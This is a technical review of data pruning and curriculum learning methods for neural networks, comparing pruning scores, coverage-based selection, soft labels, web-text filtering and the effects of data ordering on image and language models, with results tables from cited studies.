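Data pruning removes examples from a labeled dataset so that later models can train on less data. A pruning rule can use every label and a network trained on the whole dataset, so it has no cold start. Rules that keep the hardest examples work when they remove up to half of CIFAR-10, but when they remove 90%, they can lose to random selection by more than 50 points.

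### How score-based pruning works

Most pruning methods follow the same steps:

1. Train one or more networks on the full dataset, sometimes for only a few passes.
2. Use these networks to give every example a difficulty score.
3. Remove the easiest examples until the dataset reaches the target size.
4. Train a new network, from random parameters, on what remains.

The reasoning is that easy examples are redundant. A network that has seen thousands of clear photographs of trucks learns little from one more.

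Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, introduced two scores of this kind. GraNd is the average length of an example's gradient, which measures how strongly the example pushes the network's parameters:

GraNd(x, y) = E‖∇L(x, y)‖.

The average is over networks with different random starting parameters, ten of them in the experiments. EL2N is a simpler approximation. It compares the predicted probabilities p(x) with the label y, written as a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other:

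EL2N(x, y) = E‖p(x) − y‖.

Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. If a network predicts (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the score is √(0.1² + 0.05² + 0.05²), or 0.12. If it predicts (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the score is 1.21, close to the maximum of 1.41.

Paul and colleagues justify GraNd with a bound. Removing one example from a training step changes how fast the loss on any other example falls, but by no more than a constant times the removed example's gradient length. An example with a low score therefore has little influence at that step. A high score doesn't guarantee much influence, however, because large gradients may point in opposite directions and cancel out. The bound also applies only to removing a single example, and the small effects of removing 45,000 easy images can add up.

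The forgetting score comes from Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*. Let cₜ be 1 if the network classifies the example correctly at check t, and 0 if it does not. The score is

forgetting(x, y) = the number of checks t with cₜ = 1 and cₜ₊₁ = 0.

An image with the record right, wrong, right, right, wrong scores 2.

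EL2N scores work about as well as forgetting scores, and they need only a few passes of training. Paul and colleagues removed half of CIFAR-10 and slightly improved test accuracy. An earlier version of their paper also reported good results for GraNd scores taken before training, but Kirsch traced those results to a software bug. The corrected version reports that these scores perform poorly.

### The collapse at high pruning rates

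*Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared several scores at five pruning rates. AUM is the gap between the predicted probability of the correct class and that of the most probable other class, measured across training, and a small gap marks a hard example. Entropy selects the images for which a trained network's predictions are most uncertain. Moderate instead keeps images that are neither very typical nor very unusual. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. Training on the full dataset gives 95.2%.

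| Selection | 30% removed | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.3 | 93.4 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 79.0 |
| Forgetting | 95.4 | 95.3 | 90.6 | 62.7 | 34.0 |
| EL2N | 95.4 | 94.6 | 87.5 | 70.3 | 22.3 |
| AUM | 95.1 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 57.8 | 28.1 |
| Entropy | 94.4 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 66.5 |
| Moderate | 93.9 | 92.6 | 90.6 | 87.3 | 81.0 |

Forgetting, EL2N and AUM beat random selection by 1 to 2 points when half the images are pruned, a rate that leaves little room for improvement. When 90% are pruned, the same three scores do worse than random selection by 45 to 57 points.

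On CIFAR-100, the losses begin at a lower pruning rate. With half of the dataset removed, random selection reached 71.1% accuracy and the forgetting score 68.6%, while AUM and EL2N did even worse. The number of images left per class may explain the difference, since removing half of CIFAR-100 leaves 250 training images per class, while removing 90% of CIFAR-10 leaves about 500.

With 90% of ImageNet pruned, random selection reached 52.3% accuracy, compared with 13.0% for EL2N and 9.9% for AUM. The forgetting score did as well as random selection, probably because its selection was partly random. In 90 passes of training, a network can forget an image at most 45 times, so many of the 1.2 million images have the same score, and the method breaks ties at random.

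### Coverage-centric selection

Paul and colleagues had already seen accuracy fall sharply at extreme pruning rates, and suggested that the hardest examples cover the data badly. Keeping only those examples could leave a whole group of ordinary images out of the training set, even if such images are common in the test set.

Zheng and colleagues measured coverage as the average distance from a test image to the nearest selected image, using the features of a network trained on all the data. A smaller distance means better coverage. At a pruning rate of 50%, selecting by forgetting score and selecting at random gave similar distances, 0.511 and 0.509. At 90%, the forgetting score gave clearly worse coverage, with a distance of 0.631 against 0.589 for random selection. Easy images tend to lie in crowded regions, where each one is close to many test images. Keeping the hardest images leaves plenty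 of easy ones when pruning is light, but can remove them all when it is heavy.

Their method, coverage-centric coreset selection (CCS), samples across all levels of difficulty:

1. It discards a fixed share of the hardest examples, which are the most likely to have wrong labels.
2. It divides the remaining range of scores into 50 bands of equal width.
3. It divides the budget equally among the bands. If a band has fewer examples than its share, the method takes all of them and passes the rest of the share to the other bands.
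4. It selects at random within each band.

For example, suppose a pool of 10,000 images has three bands and the budget is 1,000:

| Band | Images | Hardest first | Random (expected) | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 100 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 450 |
| Easy | 8,900 | 0 | 890 | 450 |

Equal shares give hard images more weight than random selection does, but keep enough easy ones to represent the bulk of the pool.

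At a 90% pruning rate, CCS with AUM scores reached 86.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 7.04 points more than random selection. It also beat random selection by 10.3 points on CIFAR-100 and by 5.0 points on ImageNet (57.4% against 52.3%, from one run each). Random selection therefore leaves real room for improvement at this rate. Moser and colleagues likewise describe random sampling as increasingly suboptimal above 90%.

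Both parts of the method matter. With forgetting scores on CIFAR-10, using the bands alone gave 59.4% accuracy, removing hard images without using the bands gave 80.6%, and doing both gave 85.7%. Zheng and colleagues also sampled images at random, giving harder ones a higher probability, but this reached 77.7%, slightly below uniform random selection.

CCS needs scores from a network trained on the full dataset, so it saves time only if several later models use the subset. Those models can be larger than the one that produced the scores. A 50-layer network trained on images chosen with an 18-layer network reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 78.9% when trained on random images. Zheng and colleagues also searched for the best share of hard examples to discard, which requires training a model for each candidate share. At a 90% pruning rate, the best share was 30% on CIFAR-10 and 50% on CIFAR-100.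 With one band and nothing discarded, CCS is the same as random selection, so a well-tuned version should never do worse than it. Gains of 5 to 10 points are still too large to credit to tuning alone.

### How much coverage explains

The published measurements show that coverage, at least by this measure, is only part of the explanation:

| Selection on CIFAR-10 | Pruning rate | Average distance | Accuracy |
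|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | 80% | 0.580 | 62.7% |
| Random | 90% | 0.589 | 79.0% |
| CCS with forgetting | 90% | 0.592 | 85.7% |
| Forgetting | 90% | 0.631 | 34.0% |

At 80% pruning, the forgetting score keeps twice as many images as random selection does at 90% and covers the test set slightly better, yet its accuracy is 16 points lower. CCS covers the test set no better than random selection does, yet its accuracy is almost 7 points higher. An average distance can hide gaps, and it also doesn't measure how well the selected images represent the images around them. An odd photograph of a cat may be close to many ordinary cat photographs and still represent them poorly.

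Another experiment by Paul and colleagues suggests that the very hardest examples are a problem. They ranked the CIFAR-10 images by EL2N and trained on a sliding window containing 40% of them. Accuracy rose as the window moved towards harder images, but fell once it included the hardest ones. The best window left out about 500 of the hardest images. When the researchers gave 10% of the images random labels, the best window left out more of the hardest images. Many of the hardest images had wrong labels, odd angles or unusual backgrounds.

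### Why more data may not repair the result

A large enough pool might seem to solve the problem, since even 10% of it would then contain many examples. Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, prove that this can fail. Suppose a rule keeps the share r of examples with the best scores. As the pool grows, the cut-off settles at a fixed value, and the kept examples come from a fixed region A of the data. Training then minimises

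E[L | example lies in A]

instead of the average loss over the whole population. More data makes the estimate of this average more precise, but it remains the wrong average. Random pruning has no such region, so its result approaches the best the model can do.

This distortion can reverse what a model learns. Suppose that 90% of examples with a certain input are positive and 10% are negative. A good model gives the positive label a probability of 0.9, so its error is 0.1 on each positive example and 0.9 on each negative one. If we keep only the hardest 10%, we keep exactly the negative examples, and a model trained on them learns that this input is always negative. Ten times as much data wouldn't help, because the hardest 10% would still all be negative.

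The same happens in Ayed and Hayou's experiment with logistic regression. If the more likely label at some point has probability q, examples with that label have an error of 1 − q, at most one half, and examples with the other label have an error of q, at least one half. A moderate cut-off keeps many useful points near the boundary between the classes. Once the cut-off rises above one half, every kept example has the less likely label. This happened when the rule kept 20% of the examples, and the predominant labels on the two sides of the boundary were swapped.

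The general theorems assume that the score is a continuous function of each example on its own, that no large group of examples shares the same score, and that training finds the best possible fit. For two-class problems, Ayed and Hayou prove that any rule whose score uses the labels will fail at a small enough r, provided the model is flexible enough and some inputs can have either label. In a separate theorem, they prove that almost any rule that ignores labels fails on some data distribution.

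The theory assumes a fixed model and data that grows without limit, so it doesn't cover networks that grow with their data. It is also a weaker explanation for CIFAR-10, where few images could reasonably have two labels. The missing regions probably matter more there, because the training loss doesn't constrain a network's predictions in regions where it has no examples.

Ayed and Hayou correct the distortion by adding random examples. A share α of the budget goes to the top scores and the rest to a random sample of the rejected examples. Each random example gets the weight

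(1 − αr) / ((1 − α)r),

while each top-scoring example has a weight of 1. With 10,000 examples, r = 0.1 and α = 0.9, the method keeps the top 900 and a random 100 of the other 9,100. Each random example has a weight of 91 and stands for the 91 rejected examples it represents. The weighted loss is then an unbiased estimate of the true average.

The correction increases variance. By the usual formula for effective sample size, these 1,000 examples are equivalent to only about 120 equally weighted ones. This helps explain why random selection still beat the corrected method in logistic regression when both kept 10% of the data. At higher shares, the corrected method reached the same error as random selection with one-half to one-third as much data.

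On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the correction consistently improved three scoring methods at high pruning rates. With the best α for each setting, the corrected methods did better than random selection, though not always significantly. In active learning, by contrast, Farquhar and colleagues found that unbiased weights did not help neural networks. This correction may work better because it also adds examples from regions the score had excluded.

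### Easy examples when data is scarce

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion about hard examples in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022). They studied a perceptron, a classifier with a flat boundary, trained on labels from a "teacher" perceptron. An example's margin is its distance from the boundary of a briefly trained "probe" classifier, and is negative if the probe classifies the example wrongly. Examples with small margins are hard.

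The best rule depended on the number of examples per parameter. When there were few, keeping the hardest examples did worse than random selection, and keeping the easiest worked better. When there were many, keeping the hardest did much better than random selection. Easy examples show roughly which way the boundary runs, and a learner needs to know this before the fine detail in hard examples can help. The two-region theory of label budgets predicts a similar reversal. Sorscher and colleagues found the reversal again with a neural network on CIFAR-10, using EL2N scores, and suggest that earlier studies missed it because they started from large datasets.

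When data is plentiful, pruning can help a great deal. With random selection, the perceptron's error is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so halving the error takes twice the data. Pruning more aggressively as the pool grew could make error fall at least exponentially with the number of examples kept. Keeping a fixed share of a growing pool helped only temporarily, after which error fell at the same slow rate as with random selection.

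The exponential gain also requires an accurate score. If the probe's boundary is 10 degrees away from the true one, keeping less than 24% of a very large pool brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit rises to 46%.

These results seem to conflict with Ayed and Hayou's, but the perceptron's labels contain no noise and a flat boundary fits them perfectly, so hard examples are informative and never misleading. Ayed and Hayou got a similar result on synthetic data with a linear rule and no noise, where GraNd beat the usual rate of improvement once there was enough data. But GraNd did poorly at high pruning rates on their nonlinear and noisy datasets.

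ImageNet is closer to the difficult case. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten pruning scores on it. Most beat random selection, but only a few matched the full dataset's accuracy with 80% of the images. Every score also made the classes less balanced, so the researchers partly rebalanced them in all their ImageNet experiments. They suggest that ImageNet may be unusually hard to prune because its creators had already filtered out uninformative images.

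### Soft labels

A dataset normally gives each image a *hard label*, which names a single class. A *soft label* gives a probability for every class, such as 70% wolf, 25% dog and 5% fox. In *Rethinking Coreset Selection*, Mohanty, Vattivella and Mopuri (2026) trained a teacher network on the full dataset and used its predictions as soft labels for selected images. They then trained a new network to match those labels.

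The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 for random selection and three of the nine coreset methods in the main comparison. DUAL combines difficulty with uncertainty, and CLD favours images whose loss rises and falls with the loss on validation images.

| Selection | Labels | 1% kept | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Hard | 12.8 | 31.9 | 41.0 | 52.8 |
| GraNd | Hard | 3.7 | 7.9 | 12.8 | 32.0 |
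| DUAL | Hard | 15.1 | 38.4 | 53.4 | 57.6 |
| CLD | Hard | 8.7 | 23.1 | 36.0 | 52.3 |
| Random | Soft | 36.1 | 57.4 | 58.5 | 59.2 |
| GraNd | Soft | 18.9 | 56.4 | 58.1 | 60.1 |
| DUAL | Soft | 20.4 | 49.2 | 62.0 | 63.1 |
| CLD | Soft | 14.2 | 40.0 | 57.0 | 66.2 |

Random selection with soft labels beat every coreset method with hard labels, but that comparison changes the labels as well as the images. When all methods used soft labels, random selection beat all nine coreset methods on the 1% and 5% subsets, though its lead at 5% was tiny. At 20%, seven of the nine beat random selection, CLD by 7 points. The paper's claim that random selection is "on par or better" therefore fits small subsets best.

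CCS needed a separate comparison because it uses a different training schedule. With soft labels, it beat random selection by 7.4 points at 5%, 1.9 at 10% and 0.1 at 20%.

On ImageNet, soft labels nearly eliminated the differences between methods. With 10% of the images and hard labels, accuracy ranged from 38.8% to 55.1%. With soft labels, it ranged from 58.1% to 59.6%, and random selection was at the top. Better training similarly reduced the differences between active learning methods on CIFAR-10.

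At 5% of CIFAR-100, GraNd trailed random selection by 24 points with hard labels but by only 1 point with soft labels, although it kept the hardest images in both cases. So lost coverage of the images can't fully explain its failure. A soft label on a strange picture of a wolf also indicates that wolves resemble dogs, and this extra information may make up for some of the missing ordinary pictures.

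The student also benefits from images that the pruning removed, because the teacher learned from all of them. A project without enough compute to train on the full dataset once cannot use this baseline. But forgetting scores and AUM also need a network trained on the full dataset, and that network could serve as the teacher with little extra compute. Anyone who proposes such a score should therefore compare it with random selection using soft labels.

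### What the score is based on

A pruning rule combines a representation of each example, such as its loss or gradient, with a way of selecting examples based on that representation. Du, Song and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately in *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning*. They trained more than 1,200 language models on three tasks: hate speech detection, common-sense reasoning and dialogue summarisation.

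The representation affected which examples a method chose more than the selection rule did. Two random selections of 30% of the data would share about 30% of their examples. On hate speech, the selections made by two different rules that both used gradients shared 79%. When one rule was applied to gradients and separately to hidden states (the network's internal representation of a text), the two selections shared only 26%, even though both were meant to contain difficult examples.

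The mathematics of a simple two-class model explains why. Let h be an example's hidden state and z its scaled distance from the decision boundary, positive if the model is correct. The length of the gradient in the final layer is

‖h‖ / (1 + eᶻ).

At the boundary, z = 0 and the gradient is half as long as h. For a confidently correct example with z = 5, the gradient is less than 1% as long as h. Gradients therefore spread out the examples near the boundary and place the easy ones close together. Distances between hidden states don't reflect the boundary or the label. In a synthetic test, a difficulty rule applied to hidden states mostly selected examples that the model classified correctly by a wide margin.

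Methods that used hidden states did no better than random selection on any task, even when Du and colleagues first fine-tuned the network that produced those states. Two rules that select hard examples became competitive only when they kept more than 30% of the data. Below that, models trained on the selected examples did about as well as guessing or always predicting the most common class.

Gradient methods did well on most tasks, but they sometimes needed adjustment. LESS selects examples whose gradients resemble those of validation examples. Only 10% of the hate-speech dataset is hateful, and LESS selected very few hateful examples until the budget reached 90%. It performed well on that dataset only after the researchers forced it to keep the original mix of labels, which a random sample roughly keeps anyway.

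Hidden states had worked in earlier studies that kept most of the data or cleaned noisy text for pretraining. Du and colleagues suggest these conditions may explain the different results.

### Filtering web text for pretraining

Developers first train language models on large amounts of web text, much of which is spam, menus or garbled fragments, so selection can help far more here. They usually select for quality rather than difficulty, because a page of random characters is very hard to predict but not worth learning.

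A common tool for filtering is fastText, the classifier that Prabhu and colleagues used for active learning. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced a benchmark for comparing pretraining datasets, trained versions of fastText on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 of ordinary web text. The sources of good text included Wikipedia and forum posts paired with their highest-voted answers. The classifier estimates how likely each page is to belong with the good examples, and the filter keeps the pages with the highest estimates.

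A rough calculation shows how much the benefit of filtering depends on the share of junk in the pool. Suppose a developer trains on a fixed amount of text, and 80% of the pool is junk that teaches the model nothing. Only a fifth of a random selection is useful, so a perfect filter provides five times as much useful text. Sorscher and colleagues cite an estimate that a large language model's loss is proportional to P^(−0.095), where P is the amount of training data. By that estimate, five times as much useful data reduces the loss by about 14%, since 5^(−0.095) is about 0.86. If only 2% of the pool is junk, as in a carefully curated benchmark, a perfect filter reduces the loss by about 0.2%.

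The size of the pool also matters. Pruning 90% of CIFAR-10 discards about 45,000 mostly good images, but a developer filtering the web can replace each rejected page with a better one because the web has far more pages than the model will train on. The main advantage of a random sample is that it represents the pool, which helps less when the pool differs from what the model should learn, as when it contains a lot of spam.

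Even so, a filter has to measure the right thing. *DsDm* (2024) selects text by estimating how much each example would improve a model's performance on target tasks. In tests with 125-million-parameter models, the other selection methods were not much better than random on two targets, reading comprehension (SQuAD) and a set of algorithm problems. DsDm improved performance on both, and its models consistently matched a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on random text with more than ten times the compute. Models trained on the text with the worst estimates did much worse than those trained on random text. Differences this large in both directions are good evidence that there is room to improve on random selection.

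The best cut-off probably depends on the available compute. In *DsDm*, several passes over the highest-ranked text worked better than fewer passes over a wider selection. A much longer training run would have to repeat the same text many more times, and the model should learn less from each repetition, so a looser filter may then be better.

A quality filter can also lose coverage. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined pages that a fastText classifier had given a 0% chance of being high quality and found that many were well written and informative. The classifier had probably learned to treat the question-and-answer format as a sign of quality, so it rejected news articles and other ordinary prose. A filter with this fault may still beat random selection if most of what it removes is junk, but the model will be trained on too little of some useful kinds of writing.

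## Curriculum learning: ordered data against shuffled data

A developer can also keep the whole dataset and choose only the order of the examples, usually from easy to hard. In the largest comparison on images, ordering by difficulty did no better than a random order. More recent work on language models has found some gains from ordering, and a reason earlier experiments may have missed them.

### Difficulty scores and pacing functions

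*When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) builds a curriculum from two parts. A difficulty score ranks the examples from easiest to hardest, and a pacing function g(t) sets how many of the ranked examples are available at step t. The model trains on random batches drawn from the available examples.

A pacing function has two settings: b is the share of the dataset available at the start, and a is the share of training time that passes before everything is available. For N examples and T training steps, a linear pacing function is

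g(t) = N · [b + (1 − b) · t/(aT)], up to a maximum of N.

With 50,000 images, b = 0.2 and a = 0.8, the model starts on the 10,000 easiest images. It has 30,000 available after 40% of training and all 50,000 after 80%. If b = 1, the curriculum is the same as ordinary training.

Wu and colleagues scored each image's difficulty by how reliably networks classify it after training on random subsets that leave it out. Scores based on a network's loss, or on how early it learns an image, gave similar rankings, so the choice of score probably matters little.

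### The random-order control

A curriculum puts the examples in order and also makes the dataset smaller at the start. A model that begins with 10,000 images trains on each of them more often, whichever images they are, and this repetition alone could help or harm it.

To separate the effect of difficulty ordering from the effect of a growing dataset, Wu and colleagues applied the same pacing functions to randomly ranked images as a control. If an easy-first curriculum beats ordinary training but only ties with a random order under the same pacing, the gain came from the growing dataset, not the difficulty score.

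"When Do Curricula Work?" combined 180 pacing functions with three orders (easy first, hard first and random), for a total of 540 strategies. It ran each strategy three times on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and trained more than 25,000 models across all its experiments.

A search this large will produce some good results by luck. If 180 settings are equally good and their scores differ only by noise, the best score will typically be about 2.7 standard deviations above the average. The researchers therefore also trained 540 models in the ordinary way, divided them into 180 groups of three, and used the best group as a baseline.

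Many strategies beat the average of the ordinary runs, but none significantly beat the baseline that accounted for the search. The order also made no visible difference. A random order produced the highest mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the best single run on CIFAR-100. The same test on FOOD101, a set of 75,000 training photographs of food, also showed no significant gain.

One possible reason is that networks already learn easy images first. Wu and colleagues compared 142 combinations of network and training method on shuffled data and found that similar networks learned the images in much the same order. Easy-first curricula didn't change that order, but hard-first curricula made networks learn difficult images sooner.

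### Short training and wrong labels

Easy-first order helped when training was very short. It made no difference at 17,600 steps, but it beat ordinary training at 1,760 steps and by a larger margin at 352, which is a single pass through the data. Hard-first order did not help. At 352 steps, random order with pacing also beat ordinary training consistently, so part of the gain came from repeating a smaller set of images. Easy-first order did better still, so the rest came from the order.

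This doesn't necessarily save computation, because the difficulty scores, like those used in pruning, come from networks that have already trained on the data.

Easy-first order also won by a large margin when the researchers gave 20% to 80% of the CIFAR-100 images wrong labels. The mislabelled images had high difficulty scores, and the best pacing functions at 20% and 60% noise left them out by stopping at the easiest 80% and 40% of the data, respectively. Easy-first order beat the random-order control here too, but the gain comes from removing bad examples, as in data pruning. Training on the same clean images in shuffled order might work just as well.

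Both exceptions also appeared with photographs of food. Easy-first order helped in short training on FOOD101 and in longer training on FOOD101N, a larger version with noisy labels. The FOOD101N result comes from only one run per setting.

### Why the final model can forget the order

*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2021) studies a problem simple enough that the effect of training order can be calculated exactly. A "teacher" labels examples using only half of their features. A "student" must learn to reproduce the labels without knowing which features matter. The irrelevant features are zero in easy examples and vary widely in hard ones.

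The student's accuracy is

1/2 + (1/π) · arcsin[R / √(T(Qᵣ + ΔQᵢ))].

Here Qᵣ and Qᵢ measure the size of the student's weights on relevant and irrelevant features, T measures the size of the teacher's weights, R measures how well the student's relevant weights match the teacher's, and Δ is the variance of the irrelevant features. If the student's relevant weights point in exactly the right direction but its irrelevant weights are as large as its relevant ones, the student is always correct on easy examples, where Δ = 0. On hard examples with Δ = 1, the formula gives arcsin(1/√2) = π/4, and accuracy falls to 75%.

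The student can learn the relevant features from easy examples without interference from irrelevant ones, so it makes sense to start with them. In online learning, where the student sees each example once, easy-first order worked best when each strategy used its best settings. It mainly sped up learning and improved final accuracy only modestly. It gave no benefit when every feature was relevant. With poorly chosen settings, such as large starting weights, hard-first order could do better, which may explain some conflicting results in earlier studies.

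The curriculum's advantage disappears in *batch* learning, where the student goes over the same data repeatedly until its loss stops falling. The student's loss is convex, meaning it has a single lowest point, and the data in the final phase determine where that point is. If the loss in the final phase is (w − 3)², training ends at w = 3 whether it started from 0 or from 10. A curriculum whose last phase includes the full dataset therefore ends at the same solution as ordinary training.

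Saglietti and colleagues restored the benefit by penalising the student for moving away from w₁, its solution at the end of the previous phase. In the same example, the loss becomes

(w − 3)² + γ(w − w₁)².

With γ = 1, the student ends at 2 if w₁ = 1 and at 4 if w₁ = 5, so the first phase now affects the result. With this penalty, an easy-first curriculum could greatly improve test accuracy.

Deep networks have non-convex losses, so training on the same data in different orders could in principle lead to different solutions. The theory can't rule this out, but it fits Wu and colleagues' finding that order mattered after one pass through the data but not after many.

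### Language models that see each text once

Developers often train language models on a single pass through a huge collection of text, which is closer to online learning. *Beyond Random Sampling* (Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 500 million parameters on 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words), sorted by six measures of difficulty. Most of the sorted runs led the shuffled run early on, but the lead narrowed later. Sorting by variety of vocabulary gave a peak score 1.8% above the shuffled run's best and needed 17.9% fewer steps to get there.

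An early peak could simply mean that the easiest texts are better training data. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took the text that three of their curricula had used up to their best checkpoints (saved versions of the model), shuffled it, and trained new models on it. These models beat the random baseline but did worse than the models that had seen the same text in order, so both selection and order contributed to the gain.

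This is the right control, although the cut-off somewhat favours the ordered runs. The researchers stopped at the point where each ordered model scored highest, and a peak score is partly luck. In another experiment, which doesn't depend on that choice, they trained the final checkpoint of a curriculum run on a further 10 billion tokens of shuffled text. It finished 2.6% ahead of a model that had seen only shuffled text.

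In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models for much longer, on 300 billion tokens. In models with up to 160 million parameters, random order led to instability late in training, and the loss began to rise again. Three curricula based on vocabulary avoided most of this. At 410 million parameters, the difference had largely disappeared.

Reversing one curriculum removed much of its accuracy advantage, so the direction of the ordering matters as well as the sorting. But sorting also changed when the models saw each kind of text. Ordering by word frequency, for example, put more computer code early and more web pages late. The benefit may therefore come from the order of the sources rather than difficulty. The curricula also did not improve accuracy on every test. One raised scores on a type of question grammar by about 9 points on average, while another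 lowered scores on a different grammar test by about 14.

### How learning-rate decay hides a curriculum

The *learning rate* sets how far each training step moves a model's parameters. Developers normally lower it towards the end of training. If θₜ is the model's parameters at step t, gₜ the gradient and ηₜ the learning rate, the update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜgₜ.

The learning rate acts as a weight on the data the model sees at each step. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* that lowering the rate during training conflicts with any curriculum that saves the best data for last. In a common schedule, the rate follows a cosine curve down to nearly zero. If it reaches zero, the last tenth of the data receives less than 0.2% of the learning rate summed over the whole run, compared with 10% under a constant rate.

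Keeping the learning rate constant gives up the small steps at the end of training that average out the noise in individual batches. In *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025), a 610-million-parameter model whose rate fell to zero reached a lower loss than one trained on 2.5 times as much data with a rate that fell only to a tenth of its peak. Luo and colleagues kept the rate constant and instead reduced the noise by averaging the weights of the last six checkpoints.

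The 1.5-billion-parameter models were trained on 30 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted from low to high quality by the fastText score from DataComp-LM. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks. The second learning-rate schedule holds the rate constant for most of training and then lowers it sharply.

| Learning rate | Shuffled | Best data last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay | 49.1 | 49.7 | +0.6 |
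| Constant, then sharp decay | 50.6 | 50.3 | −0.2 |
| Constant, with weight averaging | 49.9 | 51.0 | +1.0 |

Ordering helped most when the learning rate stayed high. The cosine result fits this pattern less well, since ordering raised benchmark accuracy but also worsened the loss on held-out text. The benchmark averages have no standard deviations, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

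In the fairest comparison, the best ordered result beats the best shuffled one by only 0.4 points. The lead was larger in a second experiment, where most of the text was ordinary web pages and a smaller, better set came at the end. Sorting all the text and averaging the weights scored 48.7, compared with 47.5 for shuffling within each phase and using standard decay. Lowering the learning rate no further than a third of its peak, while still averaging the weights, raised the lead to a little over 1.6 points. This is good evidence that order can matter, because the models saw the same text and the researchers tried several final learning rates for both orders.

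Other groups have seen the same conflict. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model trained on more curated text in the last 10% of training. When the learning rate had stayed high until then, the extra curated text gave the best score of the experiment, 38.10, but under cosine decay it slightly lowered the score. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) reports that when the learning rate falls to zero, models retain little of the data from the very end of training, so good data should come somewhat earlier.

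Learning-rate decay doesn't always hide the benefit of a curriculum. Wu and colleagues also lowered the learning rate to zero in their short runs, and easy-first order still helped. The hardest images came last in those runs, when the learning rate was low. A briefly trained network could learn least from those images, so the low rate did little harm.

Zhang and colleagues used a fixed learning rate without averaging, which favours ordered data and makes the shuffled baseline weaker than it could have been. Their experiment shows that order matters at a fixed rate, but a well-tuned shuffled run might still match their curricula.

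### Fine-tuning on reasoning problems and code

In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) found no consistent advantage for any data order when they fine-tuned six language models on artificial arithmetic and logic problems of known difficulty. They compared shuffled data with several curricula, keeping the number of training updates the same. Curricula did not consistently help even though logic puzzles seem well suited to them, since hard puzzles combine the steps of easy ones.

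In one task, the models trained on word problems with one to five steps. The table shows the share of problems with 11 or more steps that they solved after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

| Model | Before training | Shuffled | Easy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

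Three of the four models did slightly better with easy problems first, but on a second arithmetic task the small differences were mostly in the opposite direction. A lack of room to improve can't explain the ties, since the smallest models still failed about 70% of these problems. Mordig and colleagues tested only final performance at a fixed budget, so a curriculum might still have sped up learning.

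A curriculum might also make training more reliable without improving the best results. Vijayakumar, Timofte and Ignatov (2026), in *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis*, fine-tuned a language model to write code for image classifiers, moving in stages from similar example programs to varied ones. They then ran five of the stages in a random order. The best scores were similar in most stages, but under random order one round of 15 attempts produced no working program, which never happened with the curriculum.

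This is weak evidence of greater stability. If each attempt has a 20% chance of working, a round of 15 fails completely about 3.5% of the time, so one such failure in a few dozen rounds would not be unusual. Average scores were better with the curriculum in three stages and with random order in two. The comparison also used only one random order and one run of each kind.

### Curricula for preference training

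The clearest gain in fine-tuning comes from preference data. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. The pairs already had labels, so the researchers chose only their order.

They counted a pair as hard if its two responses are of similar quality, which makes the preference unclear, and a prompt as hard if a model's responses to it vary widely in how predictable they are. They divided about 64,000 pairs into nine groups using both measures and trained on one group after another. As a control, they kept the nine stages but assigned pairs to them at random. The table shows two benchmark scores for an 8-billion-parameter model, averaged over five runs. The standard deviations are roughly 0.05 for MT-Bench and 1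 for Arena-Hard.

| Order | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Random stages | 8.08 | 34.5 |
| Standard DPO | 8.15 | 35.2 |
| By complexity of prompt | 8.12 | 35.9 |
| By clarity of preference | 8.28 | 38.5 |
| By both | 8.48 | 41.2 |

Training in random stages did slightly worse than standard training, so dividing the data into stages can't explain the gain. Li and colleagues credit each measure of difficulty with about 0.20 points on MT-Bench, since ordering by clarity raises the score from 8.08 to 8.28 and adding prompt complexity raises it to 8.48. But ordering by prompt complexity alone reached only 8.12, so its contribution seems to depend on combining it with clarity.

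Part of the benefit may come from giving unclear pairs less weight. These pairs are the most likely to be mislabeled, and the curriculum puts them near the end, when the learning rate is low. Li and colleagues also tested weighting pairs by the difference in their scores without ordering them. This reached 8.20, above standard DPO but below the curriculum based on clarity, so such weighting accounts for only some of the gain.

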